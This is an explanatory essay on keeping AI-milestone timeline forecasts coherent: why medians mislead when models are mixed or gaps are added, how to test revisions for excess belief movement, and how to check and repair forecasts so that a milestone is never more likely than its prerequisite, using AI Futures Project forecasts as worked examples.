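Combining models can put medians out of order when a forecaster weights the models differently for different milestones. Suppose A is a prerequisite for B. A fast model puts A in 2027 and B in 2028, and a slow model puts them in 2035 and 2036. The forecaster gives the slow model 60% of the weight for A and the fast model 60% of the weight for B. The combined chance of A by 2028 is 40%, so A's median is 2035. The combined chance of B by 2028 is 60%, so B's median is 2028. A's median is therefore seven years after B's, even though both models put A first.

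The size of the error depends on how much the weights differ and how much the models disagree. If the fast model has weight w_A for A and a larger weight w_B for B, then

F_B(t) − F_A(t) ≤ (w_B − w_A) × (the fast model's chance of A by t − the slow model's chance of A by t).

For 2028, the right-hand side is (0.6 − 0.4) × (100% − 0%), or 20 points, which is how far B's combined chance exceeds A's. If the models agreed about A, the right-hand side would be zero and the weights wouldn't matter.

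Kokotajlo was close to that position in August 2026. The AI Futures Project estimated when an automated coder (AC) would arrive in three ways, and each forecaster chose how to weight them. One method extrapolated AI companies' revenue, another METR's task lengths, and the third "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's median estimates for the third method: the uplift was then 2, its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and AC required an uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. All three methods gave what Kokotajlo called "basically the same answer", so almost any weights would have produced a similar date.

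There can be good reasons to trust a model more for one milestone than another. Kokotajlo trusted the AI Futures Model less on what follows AC than on when AC arrives. Someone who shares Tadepalli's doubts about the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) might give a fast model based on METR's evidence less weight for TED-AI than for SAR. This can't put the dates out of order in the way the example did, because it moves weight towards the slow model for the later milestone. Giving the fast model more weight for the later milestone could.

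Weighting whole simulations is safer, as Halstead did in August 2026 when lowering the model's chances of AC. Halstead cut the chance of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Simulations with AC before 2030 therefore count about six-sevenths as much as before, and those with AC after 2035 or never count almost twice as much. Each simulation keeps its own date for TED-AI, so the new weights also move TED-AI later, and the order of milestones within each simulation stays the same.

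Halstead also changed the wait between the two milestones. He capped it at two, five or ten years in some simulations, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research. With 25% probability, he also gave it a minimum of six months, because AI research may involve delays that aren't in the model. Neither change can make the wait negative.

### Moving two dates in opposite directions

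Lifland's January 2026 forecast shows why it matters whether someone adjusts the dates of milestones or the waits between them. Lifland moved the model's AC median about a year and a half later and its TED-AI median about a year and a half earlier.

| | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| TED-AI | Mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| Gap between the medians | About 5½ years | About 2½ years |

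Lifland had separate reasons for the two changes. Lifland moved AC later mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes. The group's previous model had put a superhuman coder in December 2028. Lifland had chosen 2030 out of the same caution, and that date now looked more accurate. The current model also assumed that data would improve in step with algorithms, so a data shortage might slow progress more than the model allowed for.

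The TED-AI date moved earlier because the model left out things that would speed up progress once coding was automated. AIs could help design and build chips, and could automate much of the wider economy. Lifland also expected companies with a vast supply of AI labor to move towards research that needs less computing power, though it isn't clear how much this affected the TED-AI date.

The medians stayed in order, but the margin was smaller than the 5½-year gap suggests. If Lifland had moved AC a year and a half later and TED-AI a year and a half earlier in every simulation, TED-AI would have come first wherever the two were less than three years apart. At least 43% of simulations would have ended up in the wrong order, because with Lifland's settings that share got from AC to superintelligence, which comes after TED-AI, within three years. Lifland instead adjusted the date of AC and then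 the speed of progress after it, which can shorten the wait for TED-AI to almost nothing but can't put TED-AI before AC.

Lifland also moved AC's 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. If AC has to come before TED-AI, TED-AI's 90th percentile can't be earlier than 2085. An adjustment that makes TED-AI's median earlier may therefore have to make its late percentiles later, which is easy to miss when adjusting the two distributions by hand.

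### SAR from one method, TED-AI from another

In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues compared several ways of dating SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AIs' research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much research speeds up per point of a general capability score | July or December 2027 |
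| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The dates differ by more than a year, so the choice of method matters here, though it didn't for Kokotajlo in August. It is reasonable to prefer the latest date, because the AI Futures Model had just failed to predict the acceleration. But that date may be too late, because its method leaves out the extra speed that further automation would bring.

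A reader who chose mid-2028 for SAR would still need a date for TED-AI. The trends in the table stop at SAR, and Lifland and colleagues used the filtered model to look further ahead. The top of their range for TED-AI is a 65% chance before 2028, which puts the median at least six months before the reader's date for SAR. Taken together, these dates would mean that AI matches the top experts in nearly every field before it can replace AI researchers. None of the forecasters believed this, because they all expected SAR in 2027 as well.

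A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson makes the clash worse. It predicts superintelligence in about a year, around the end of 2027, if software improvements alone can set off a runaway acceleration. Combined with a mid-2028 date for SAR, this would put superintelligence before the AI researchers that are supposed to build it. The two dates also rest on different conditions, since the mid-2028 date doesn't assume a runaway acceleration.

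Averaging the methods wouldn't necessarily help. The median of all five SAR dates falls in the second half of 2027. Only one model in the table continues to TED-AI, and if it put TED-AI six months after its own SAR date, TED-AI would arrive in August 2027, possibly before the median SAR date. The four slower methods would have dropped out of the TED-AI calculation, just as the people who answered "never" dropped out of the survey.

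The filtered model avoids this problem as long as the SAR and TED-AI dates use the same filter. Filtering keeps or discards whole simulations, so both dates come from the same futures. When Lifland and colleagues also required the simulations to match an estimate for May 2026, the dates became later, so a SAR date from the stricter filter shouldn't be paired with a TED-AI date from the looser one.

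A reader who prefers mid-2028 for SAR can add the model's wait between SAR and TED-AI to that date, so a six-month wait would put TED-AI at the end of 2028. The wait shouldn't come from the fastest simulations, though. In the original version of the AI Futures Model, progress after automation tends to be faster when automation comes early, so a later SAR should usually come with a longer wait. Kokotajlo was not sure that this link is right. If automation comes late, companies will have built up far more computing power, and progress afterwards could be extremely fast.

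## How should the gap between two milestones, and later revisions, agree with the dates?

Some forecasters publish a date for milestone A and a separate forecast of the gap between A and a later milestone B. In any single future, B's date is A's date plus the gap, but adding the two medians can give a median for B that is wrong by years, or even one that puts B before one of its prerequisites. Dates and gaps can also become inconsistent if a forecaster later revises one but not the other.

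### Why medians don't add

Suppose the wait for A and the further wait from A to B are independent, and each follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 years. Under this distribution, the chance that a wait ends in the next year is the same however long it has already lasted. Each wait has a median of 10 × ln 2 ≈ 6.9 years, so the two medians add up to 13.9 years.

The probability that both waits have ended within t years is 1 − (1 + t/10)e^(−t/10). This is only 40% at 13.9 years and reaches 50% at 16.8 years, which is the true median for B.

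There is a 25% chance that both waits are shorter than their medians, so that B arrives before year 13.9, and a 25% chance that both are longer, so that B arrives after year 13.9. In the other 50% of cases, one wait is shorter than its median and the other is longer. The shorter wait can fall at most 6.9 years below its median, but the longer one can exceed its median by any amount, so B arrives after year 13.9 in about 69% of these cases.

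Means do add, so B's mean here is 20 years, twice the mean of each wait. Medians of independent waits also add if each distribution is symmetric. But forecasts of AI milestones usually have a long tail of late dates, so adding the medians tends to give a date that is too early.

### When the gap depends on the date of A

The two waits may not be independent. This table keeps the same two exponential waits and changes only the relationship between them.

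| Relationship | B's 10th percentile | B's median | B's 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The later A is, the longer the gap | 2.1 years | 13.9 years | 46.1 years |
| Independent | 5.3 years | 16.8 years | 38.9 years |
| The later A is, the shorter the gap | 14.0 years | 16.7 years | 30.5 years |

In the top and bottom rows, A's date determines the gap exactly. If a later A always brings a longer gap, B's median is the sum of A's median and the median gap, and the same is true of every other percentile. If a later A always brings a shorter gap, B has no chance of arriving in the first 13.8 years, but the median alone would not show this because it is almost the same as it is for independent waits.

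Adding the medians can also give a date that is too late. Here are three equally likely futures in which the gap is shorter when A comes later.

| A arrives | Gap | B arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 9 years | 2037 |
| 2036 | 8 years | 2044 |
| 2037 | 1 year | 2038 |

A's median is 2036 and the median gap is 8 years, which add up to 2044. B's median is 2038.

The correct method is to find B's probability for each possible date of A, then average these probabilities, using the probabilities of A's dates as weights:

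F_B(t) = the sum, over every date s, of P(A arrives at s) × P(gap ≤ t − s, given that A arrives at s).

For example, suppose a forecaster gives A a 50% chance of arriving in 2028, a 30% chance of arriving in 2032, and a 20% chance of arriving after 2033 or never. If A arrives in 2028, B has an 80% chance of following by the end of 2033. If A arrives in 2032, that chance is 30%. B's overall chance of arriving by the end of 2033 is therefore 0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 49%. The remaining 20% adds nothing because B can't follow A by the end of 2033 if A hasn't arrived by then.

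A simulation does this averaging automatically, because each run has its own date for A and its own gap, but the result still depends on how the modellers link the two. In the AI Futures Project's original model, simulations with early automation are more likely to have fast later progress. Counting only improvements in research taste, each doubling of AI's boost to research takes less than about 0.7 times as long as the one before in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

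This link exists because some parameter settings make automation more powerful both before and after coding is automated, and because the group assumed that AIs that improve quickly at coding will tend to improve quickly at research taste. If Kokotajlo's doubts about the link are justified, it could be weaker or even reversed.

### From an automated coder to superintelligence

At the end of 2025, Lifland published a median date of mid-2032 and gave artificial superintelligence (ASI) a 30% chance of arriving within one year of an automated coder (AC) and a 60% chance within three years. The passage with the median doesn't name its milestone. The AI Futures Project confirmed in April 2026 that Lifland's previous median was for AC, but it gave the date as early 2032, not mid-2032.

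If the probability of ASI rises steadily between one and three years after AC, Lifland's median gap is about two years and four months. Adding this gap to the AC median of mid-2032 puts ASI near the end of October 2034, about two months before Lifland's January 2035 median for top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). But Lifland's forecasts don't imply that ASI would come before TED-AI.

The two published figures do imply a minimum probability that ASI arrives by mid-2035. ASI must arrive by then if AC arrives by mid-2032 and the gap is at most three years. If the gap is independent of AC's date, the probability of both, and therefore the minimum, is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

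The minimum is lower if we don't assume that the AC date and the gap are independent. Of 100 equally likely futures, 50 have AC by mid-2032 and 60 have a gap of three years or less. Those add up to 110, so at least 10 futures must have both. The probability Lifland gives to ASI by mid-2035 must therefore be at least 10%.

| Link between AC's date and the gap | Chance of AC by mid-2032 and ASI within three years of it |
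|---|---|
| Early AC brings a short gap as often as possible | 50% |
| None | 30% |
| Early AC brings a long gap as often as possible | 10% |

The chance Lifland gives ASI of arriving by mid-2035 could be higher than the figure in the relevant row. AC might arrive in 2028 and ASI five years later, or AC might arrive in 2034 and ASI within months. But Lifland's median for TED-AI is January 2035, so if ASI can't come before TED-AI, Lifland can't give ASI more than a 50% chance of arriving by then.

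The one-year figure implies much less. If the date and the gap are independent, ASI has at least a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance of arriving by mid-2033. Without that assumption the minimum is zero, because an early AC (50%) and a very short gap (30%) might never occur together. The minimum for the three-year figure would also be zero if Lifland had kept the model's original estimate of 43% instead of raising it to 60%.

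These minimums can show that a set of forecasts is inconsistent. If Lifland had also given ASI a 5% chance by mid-2035, his three figures would have been inconsistent whatever the link between AC's date and the gap. A 20% chance would have been possible, but only if an earlier AC tended to be followed by a longer gap, and the model assumes the opposite.

### Revisions and the passage of time

A coherent forecaster can expect new evidence to change their probability that a milestone arrives by a fixed date, but not to raise or lower it on average. Suppose someone gives A a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and is waiting for a research report. Good results would raise the chance to 60%, and bad results would lower it to 20%. If the two are equally likely, the average is still 40%. If good results are more likely, the average is above 40%, and the forecaster's current probability should already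 be higher.

Rises and falls don't have to be equally likely, though. A forecaster might see a 90% chance of a rise of two percentage points and a 10% chance of a fall of 18 points, which also average to zero.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo had private information that pointed to earlier dates. He planned to update his forecast in one to three months and expected to move towards "somewhat shorter timelines". A coherent forecaster would have made the expected part of that change immediately. Kokotajlo may have meant only that his date was more likely to move earlier than later, which would be coherent if he also saw a small chance of a large move the other way. In April, his AC median did move earlier, although the group's main reasons were public evidence about AI's progress at coding.

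He also thought at the time that AI progress would probably slow down in the next year or two, and said that continued fast progress would make his dates earlier. This expectation was easier to defend, because the forecast already allowed for a likely slowdown, so the lack of one would be new information.

The rule against predictable drift doesn't apply to median dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks A has the same chance of arriving, about 9.4%, in every year that begins without it. This gives a median wait of seven years, so at the start of 2027 the median date is the start of 2034. If A hasn't arrived a year later, the median wait is still seven years, and the median date is now the start of 2035. It moves one year later for every year that passes without A.

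The forecaster can predict this and still be coherent. There is a 90.6% chance that A doesn't arrive in 2027, which would lower its chance of arriving by the start of 2034 from 50% to about 45%. There is a 9.4% chance that it does, which would raise that probability to 100%. The average, weighted by the chance of each case, is still 50%.

A median date that stays seven years away is therefore not proof of a mistake, at least for a while. Under this forecast, there is a 37% chance that A has not happened after ten years, but only a 5% chance after thirty. If A still hasn't happened by then, the forecaster should suspect that their yearly chance was too high. Someone unsure of the yearly chance from the start would lower it gradually with each year that passes without A, and their median would move later by more than a year each year.

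The absence of an expected advance can have the same effect. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, partly because 2025 didn't bring the unusually fast progress that had seemed quite plausible. The year's steady progress also gave some reason to raise the chance of automation by 2033, because it made the existing trend look more reliable, though the post gives this less weight. Such evidence can lower the early part of a curve and raise the later part, and a single median can't show both changes.

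### Updating one date and forgetting the others

Once A arrives, the forecast for B is A's date plus the forecast gap. If AC had arrived at the start of 2027 and Lifland's gap forecast did not depend on AC's date, ASI would have had a 60% chance of arriving by the start of 2030. But if early automation tends to bring fast progress, 60% would be too low, because it averages over all of AC's possible dates and 2027 is an early one. The forecaster therefore needs a gap forecast specific to the date A arrived.

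News about A should normally change the forecast for B even before A arrives. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved AC and TED-AI earlier by about the same amount. We would expect this if they had learned that coding was progressing faster but little about what would follow.

Problems arise when a new date for one milestone appears next to an old date for another. The August 2026 forecasts for AC in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* were:

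| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Twelve weeks later, as Lifland and colleagues reported, all three expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027. Combining the new SAR forecast with Lifland's August date for AC would put AC at least two years after SAR, even though SAR requires AC. With Halstead's date, AC would come at least a year after SAR. Kokotajlo's date was just as old but could not put AC after SAR.

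If a SAR must qualify as an AC, the new SAR forecast also implies a better-than-even chance of AC by the end of 2027. In August, Halstead and Lifland had both put that chance between 10% and 50%. Both therefore had to raise it above 50% in November, even if neither had published a new AC date.

An older forecast may differ from a newer one in its conditions as well as its evidence. Some of the AI Futures Project's dates from before August 2026 may allow for slowdowns, but its later dates don't, so updating the evidence alone might not put the dates back in order.

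### Do beliefs move too much?

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) developed a way to test a series of revisions without knowing what evidence caused them. Their idea is that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain.

The test needs repeated probabilities for a yes-or-no event, such as A arriving by 2030. If the probability is p₀ at first, then p₁ and so on, the two quantities are:

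- movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …
- uncertainty = p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%.

If beliefs follow the rules of probability and start from an accurate estimate, their expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For a single revision from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). This difference averages zero because the expected value of q is p.

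One of their examples uses two coin tosses, and it also applies to a milestone that needs two steps to succeed, each with a 50% chance. If the first step fails, the milestone's chance drops from 25% to zero, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. If the first step succeeds, the chance rises to 50% and then moves to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

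Each swing between 20% and 80% adds 0.36, the square of the change, to a forecaster's total movement but leaves them no more certain. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a coherent forecaster who starts with an accurate estimate of 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, so six such swings would cast serious doubt on the forecasts. Too little movement is much harder to detect in a single series, because confidence can reasonably grow in many tiny steps.

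With many series, the test takes the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty for each of n revisions. It then calculates

Z = √n × (average difference) ÷ (standard deviation of the differences).

If the beliefs are sound and there are enough data, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above about 2 suggests too much movement. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using this version of the test only when the total movement is at least 3. A question that starts at 50% and is eventually settled has an expected movement of 0.25, so the test needs about twelve such questions.

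They applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014, and found that the forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much on one question tended to do the same on others. Random reporting errors could explain the result only if they were implausibly large. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair, by contrast, showed almost no excess movement once the researchers removed very rapid changes.

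One possible cause is that people treat minor news as more important than it is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. AI forecasters see a constant stream of benchmark scores and new models, so they have plenty of chances to overreact. Mowshowitz accuses some of them of underreacting, arguing that many of the revisions after METR's report should have come months earlier.

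### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's records

The AI Futures Project has collected its forecasters' past medians for AGI, meaning TED-AI. Kokotajlo's begin in 2018 and Lifland's in 2021.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
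| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The two forecasters' dates were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart in January 2026. Most of the change came from Lifland, whose median moved earlier in five recorded revisions in a row between 2021 and April 2025. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of five in a row moving earlier would have been 1 in 32. This is only weak evidence that Lifland was reacting too slowly, because coherence doesn't require medians to be equally likely to move either way, and because the record is a collection of remembered and published statements rather than a forecast made at regular intervals. The run also ended in 2025,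 when both forecasters' dates moved later.

We can't tell from the table whether either of them changed his mind too much. Augenblick and Rabin proved that any series of expected values, however erratic, can be likely for a coherent person, unless we know something about how uncertain the person was. Their proof concerns means, but medians have a similar problem, because a median can jump by decades when a flat curve moves slightly.

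For example, the group worked out Kokotajlo's earliest medians, 2070 and then 2050, from his forecasts of a 30% and then a 40% chance by 2040. The median moved by 20 years, but the movement in Augenblick and Rabin's sense was only 0.1² = 0.01. The November 2020 entry is Kokotajlo's date for a 50% chance of reaching the "point of no return", not of AGI arriving.

Lifland's median crossed the end of 2033 three times between mid-2024 and April 2026, when it moved to about mid-2033. His chance of AGI by the end of 2033 must therefore have crossed 50% three times, but the medians don't show how far it moved each time. If it moved between 49% and 51%, the total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes, was 0.0012. If it moved between 40% and 60%, the total was 0.12, a hundred times larger.

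Asking a forecaster for a new probability at the old median date wouldn't help much either, because the test can't detect a mistake in a revision that starts from 50%. The old probability p at that date is 50% by definition, so the difference (2p − 1)(p − q) is zero whatever the new probability q is.

Comparing medians can also hide a revision or exaggerate one. In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept the model's median but raised the chances of both very early and very late arrival, a change that a list of medians would not show. Between then and August 2026, Lifland's AC median moved two and a half years earlier, but his 10th percentile stayed at about the middle of 2027. For anyone planning for the possibility of AC by mid-2027, its probability had therefore changed almost not at all.

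## What checks should a forecaster run, and does repairing a failure improve accuracy?

A forecaster can find most inconsistencies in a set of timelines with one table and some subtraction. Repairing them takes more thought, because the table doesn't show which number is wrong. Whether a repair improves accuracy depends largely on how the forecaster makes it.

### The checks, in order

1. Write down the exact definition of each milestone. Put every forecast on the same conditions and the same evidence, and convert any that assume something the others don't.
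2. Mark each pair of milestones as strictly ordered or only probably ordered. If an order is only probable, write down the chance that it reverses.
3. Choose one set of dates for all the milestones and write each milestone's cumulative probability at each date. Add a column for the chance that it never arrives.
4. Read along each row. The probabilities must never fall, and the last one plus the chance of "never" can't exceed 100%.
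5. Read down each column. If B strictly requires A, B's probability can't be higher than A's at any date, and B's chance of "never" can't be lower than A's.
6. If B only probably follows A, subtract A's probability from B's at every date. The largest difference can't exceed the stated chance that B comes first.
7. If there is also a forecast of the gap between two milestones, check that the dates allow it.

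The later steps are simple arithmetic, but they mean nothing unless the definitions, conditions and evidence match.

The forecaster needs to compare the milestones at shared dates because their 10th percentiles usually fall in different years. The table should include every year in which either milestone has a percentile, so that it contains all the forecaster's original numbers. Checking those years is enough if straight lines join the points, but smooth curves can still cross between them.

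Equal probabilities pass, and violations small enough to be explained by rounding should pass too. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested AI forecasters. It counted answers as inconsistent only if the violation was at least as serious as giving the two main parties a combined 110% chance of winning a US presidential election.

The probabilities a forecaster gives to different orders must also be consistent with each other. Suppose they give A a 70% chance of coming before B, and B a 70% chance of coming before C. At most two of the orders "A before B", "B before C" and "C before A" can hold at once, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 200%. The chance that C comes before A can therefore be at most 60%.

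A gap forecast can set an upper limit on B's probability as well as a lower one. If B arrives by the end of 2034, either A arrived by the end of 2031 or the gap was shorter than three years. A forecaster who gives the first possibility a 35% chance and the second a 10% chance can't consistently give B more than a 45% chance of arriving by the end of 2034.

### A forecast with reasonable medians

Suppose B strictly requires A, and a forecaster publishes these dates:

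| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2029 | 2032 | 2060 |
| B | 2028 | 2034 | 2050 |

The medians are two years apart and in the right order. To run the checks, the forecaster fills in the missing probabilities.

| Probability of arrival by the end of | 2028 | 2029 | 2032 | 2034 | 2050 | 2060 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 50% | 56% | 80% | 90% | 5% |
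| B | 10% | 14% | 38% | 50% | 90% | 92% | 7% |
| B minus A, in points | +4 | +4 | −12 | −6 | +10 | +2 | |

Both rows rise, and the "never" column is in order. But B is more likely than its prerequisite in 2028, 2029, 2050 and 2060. The failures in 2028 and 2050 would have occurred whatever numbers the forecaster filled in. A doesn't reach 10% until 2029, but B has already reached it by 2028. Similarly, A must still be below 90% in 2050, when B has reached it.

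If the order were only probable, this forecast could be coherent, but only if the forecaster gave B at least a 10% chance of coming first.

The early and late failures may have different causes. For example, the forecaster might have considered a sudden breakthrough only when thinking about B, and decades of stagnation only when thinking about A. Either scenario would affect both milestones, but the forecaster could not detect either omission from the medians.

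### Milestones with several prerequisites

If a milestone has two prerequisites, its probability by any date can't be higher than that of the less likely prerequisite. HLMI, for example, requires machines to do every mental task and every physical task. If a forecaster gives machines a 70% chance of doing every mental task by 2040 and a 50% chance of doing every physical task by then, HLMI can have at most a 50% chance by that date.

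If HLMI needs two parts that have a 70% and a 50% chance of arriving by a given date, its own chance will usually be below 50%, because both parts have to arrive. If the parts were independent, the chance of both would be 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. The lowest possible chance of both is 20%, the amount by which 70% and 50% together exceed 100%. If HLMI needs only those two parts, the forecaster's figure for it has to be between 20% and 50%. A milestone that also needs something else has no such minimum.

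Forecasters can easily overlook how much later a milestone's median should be when it has several prerequisites. If B has two independent prerequisites, each with a median of 2040, the chance that both have arrived by then is only 25%. With five, it is about 3%. A forecaster who puts B's median one year after the latest of its prerequisites' medians passes the order check, but may be assuming that the prerequisites nearly always arrive together.

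If either of two advances would be enough for B, neither is strictly a prerequisite, and B's probability can be at most the sum of theirs. If one advance has a 20% chance and the other 15%, that limit is 35%.

### Forecasting whole futures

A forecaster can avoid most of these failures by making a joint forecast, which is a list of possible futures with a date or "never" for every milestone in each. Every probability is then a share of the same list, so a milestone's probability can't fall at later dates, and B's probability can't exceed A's unless B comes before A in at least one future. The gaps between milestones agree with the dates because both come from the same futures.

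Every coherent forecast could have come from such a list. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove this in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* and credit the result to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. They write each possible outcome as a row of ones and zeros, and a forecast is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of those rows.

For a strict pair and a single date, there are three possible outcomes: neither milestone has arrived (0, 0), only A has (1, 0), or both have (1, 1). If these outcomes have probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, there is a 60% chance that A has arrived and a 40% chance that B has. No set of probabilities for these outcomes can give 40% for A and 50% for B, because A has arrived in every outcome where B has.

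A forecaster can do a rough version without software by writing out 20 futures worth 5% each, which would expose both problems in the example above. Two of the futures would have B by 2028, and the forecaster would have to decide when A arrived in those two. Four would have no A by 2050, so B could have arrived by then in at most 16 of the 20, or 80%.

All the probabilities must come from the same list of simulated futures. Suppose the true chances are 50% for A and 48% for B, and a modeller estimates each from its own batch of 100 simulated futures. B's estimate would exceed A's more than a third of the time because of random variation, even if the model never has B happen before A.

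### Why repair always improves the total score

Suppose B strictly requires A, and a forecaster gives A a 40% chance and B a 50% chance of happening by the same date. The coherent pair with the smallest sum of squared changes from these forecasts is 45% for each.

A common way to score a forecast is to take the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting arrival as 1 and non-arrival as 0, and square it. Averaged over many forecasts, this is the Brier score, and lower is better. Here are the totals for both milestones:

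| By the date | Score for 40% and 50% | Score for 45% and 45% | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has arrived | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.410 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.005 |
| Only A has arrived | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.610 | 0.3025 + 0.2025 = 0.505 | 0.105 |
| Both have arrived | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.610 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 | 0.005 |

The repaired forecast does better in every case, so the forecaster can be sure of a better total without knowing what will happen.

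A graph with A's probability on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis shows why. The three possible outcomes are the corners of a triangle, and the coherent forecasts fill it. The original pair lies just outside. The score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the outcome that occurs. Moving the pair to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners, so the score improves whichever outcome occurs. The improvement is at least the square of the distance moved, which is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

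Predd and colleagues prove that, under any continuous proper scoring rule, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens. They also prove that no alternative scores better than a coherent forecast in every outcome. A scoring rule is proper if people expect their best score only when they report what they believe. De Finetti studied the case of squared errors. Predd and colleagues' proof assumes that the total score is the sum of the scores for separate events, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the argument to more general ways of scoring.

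Not every scoring rule is proper. Predd and colleagues give the example of someone who believes an event has a 60% chance. Under squared error, announcing 65% instead raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425. If the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, announcing 65% would lower it from 0.48 to 0.47, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

The best repair depends on the scoring rule, and the choice of rule matters most when probabilities are small. If A has a 1% chance and B has 20%, the nearest consistent pair under squared error is 10.5% for each. Under a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily, it is about 4.8% for each.

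The guarantee also covers only the total score, so the score for A alone can get worse. For example, if neither milestone arrives, raising the probability of A from 40% to 45% worsens A's score.

If the order is only probable, there is a fourth possible outcome, in which B has arrived and A hasn't. If that happens, the original pair would score 0.41 and the repaired pair 0.505, so repairing the inversion can make the forecast worse.

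### Average the numbers or rethink one?

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses the same forecasts, 40% for A and 50% for B, to argue against automatic repair. If the true chances are 50% for A and 40% for B, moving both forecasts to 45% improves both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the forecast for A was already right, and averaging makes it worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the pair's total squared distance from the true chances still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025. But leaving A at 40% and lowering B to 30% would have removed the error altogether.

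Averaging can also produce a forecast that few people would believe. Giving each milestone a 45% chance implies that B is certain to have arrived by that date if A has, which is implausible for two different milestones. This happens because averaging finds the nearest coherent forecast, so it changes the probabilities only enough to remove the contradiction and leaves them equal.

So before changing any number, the forecaster should check the definitions and conditions to make sure that the order really is strict. If it is, it helps to estimate how likely B is to have arrived by the date, assuming A has. Suppose that estimate is 75%. If the forecaster trusts the 40% for A, B should be 0.75 × 40% = 30%. If they trust the 50% for B, A should be 50% ÷ 0.75, or about 67%.

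The choice between those repairs should depend on the evidence behind each number. A probability that the forecaster updated last week from a measured trend deserves more trust than one left over from last year or one extrapolated from a fitted curve. If the evidence favors neither number, averaging them is a reasonable last resort.

In the longer example, A had an 80% chance of arriving by 2050 and B had a 90% chance. Suppose B has a 95% chance of arriving by 2050 if A does. If the forecaster trusts A's figure, B's chance falls to 76%, and B's 90th percentile must move from 2050 to 2060 or later because A doesn't reach 90% until 2060. If the forecaster trusts B's figure, A's chance rises to about 95%, and A's 90th percentile moves earlier than 2050. These repairs reflect very different views of how long progress might stall, and averaging the two figures to 85% would avoid choosing between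 them.

### Are coherent people more accurate?

Coherence can also help decide whose forecasts to trust. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) gave more weight to people whose probabilities were more coherent. This improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

*The Wisdom of the Coherent*, by Collins, Mandel and colleagues, describes the experiments and reanalyses the data. Fifty-eight psychology students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 topics. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, that one or the other was, and that Armstrong wasn't. Since the two men couldn't both be first, a coherent student's probabilities for Armstrong and Aldrin add up to the probability for "one or the other".

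Collins and colleagues repaired every student's answers before comparing the averages, so any remaining gain came from the weights alone. In the best case, weighting by coherence reduced the average error by 21.4%. Weighting worked better when students answered questions on all the other topics before returning to the next statement in a set. When the related statements came one after another, students could make their answers add up even if they knew nothing about the moon landing. Spacing the statements out makes it hard for people who are guessing to remember their earlier guesses, while people who know that Armstrong was the first person on the moon still give consistent answers without trying.

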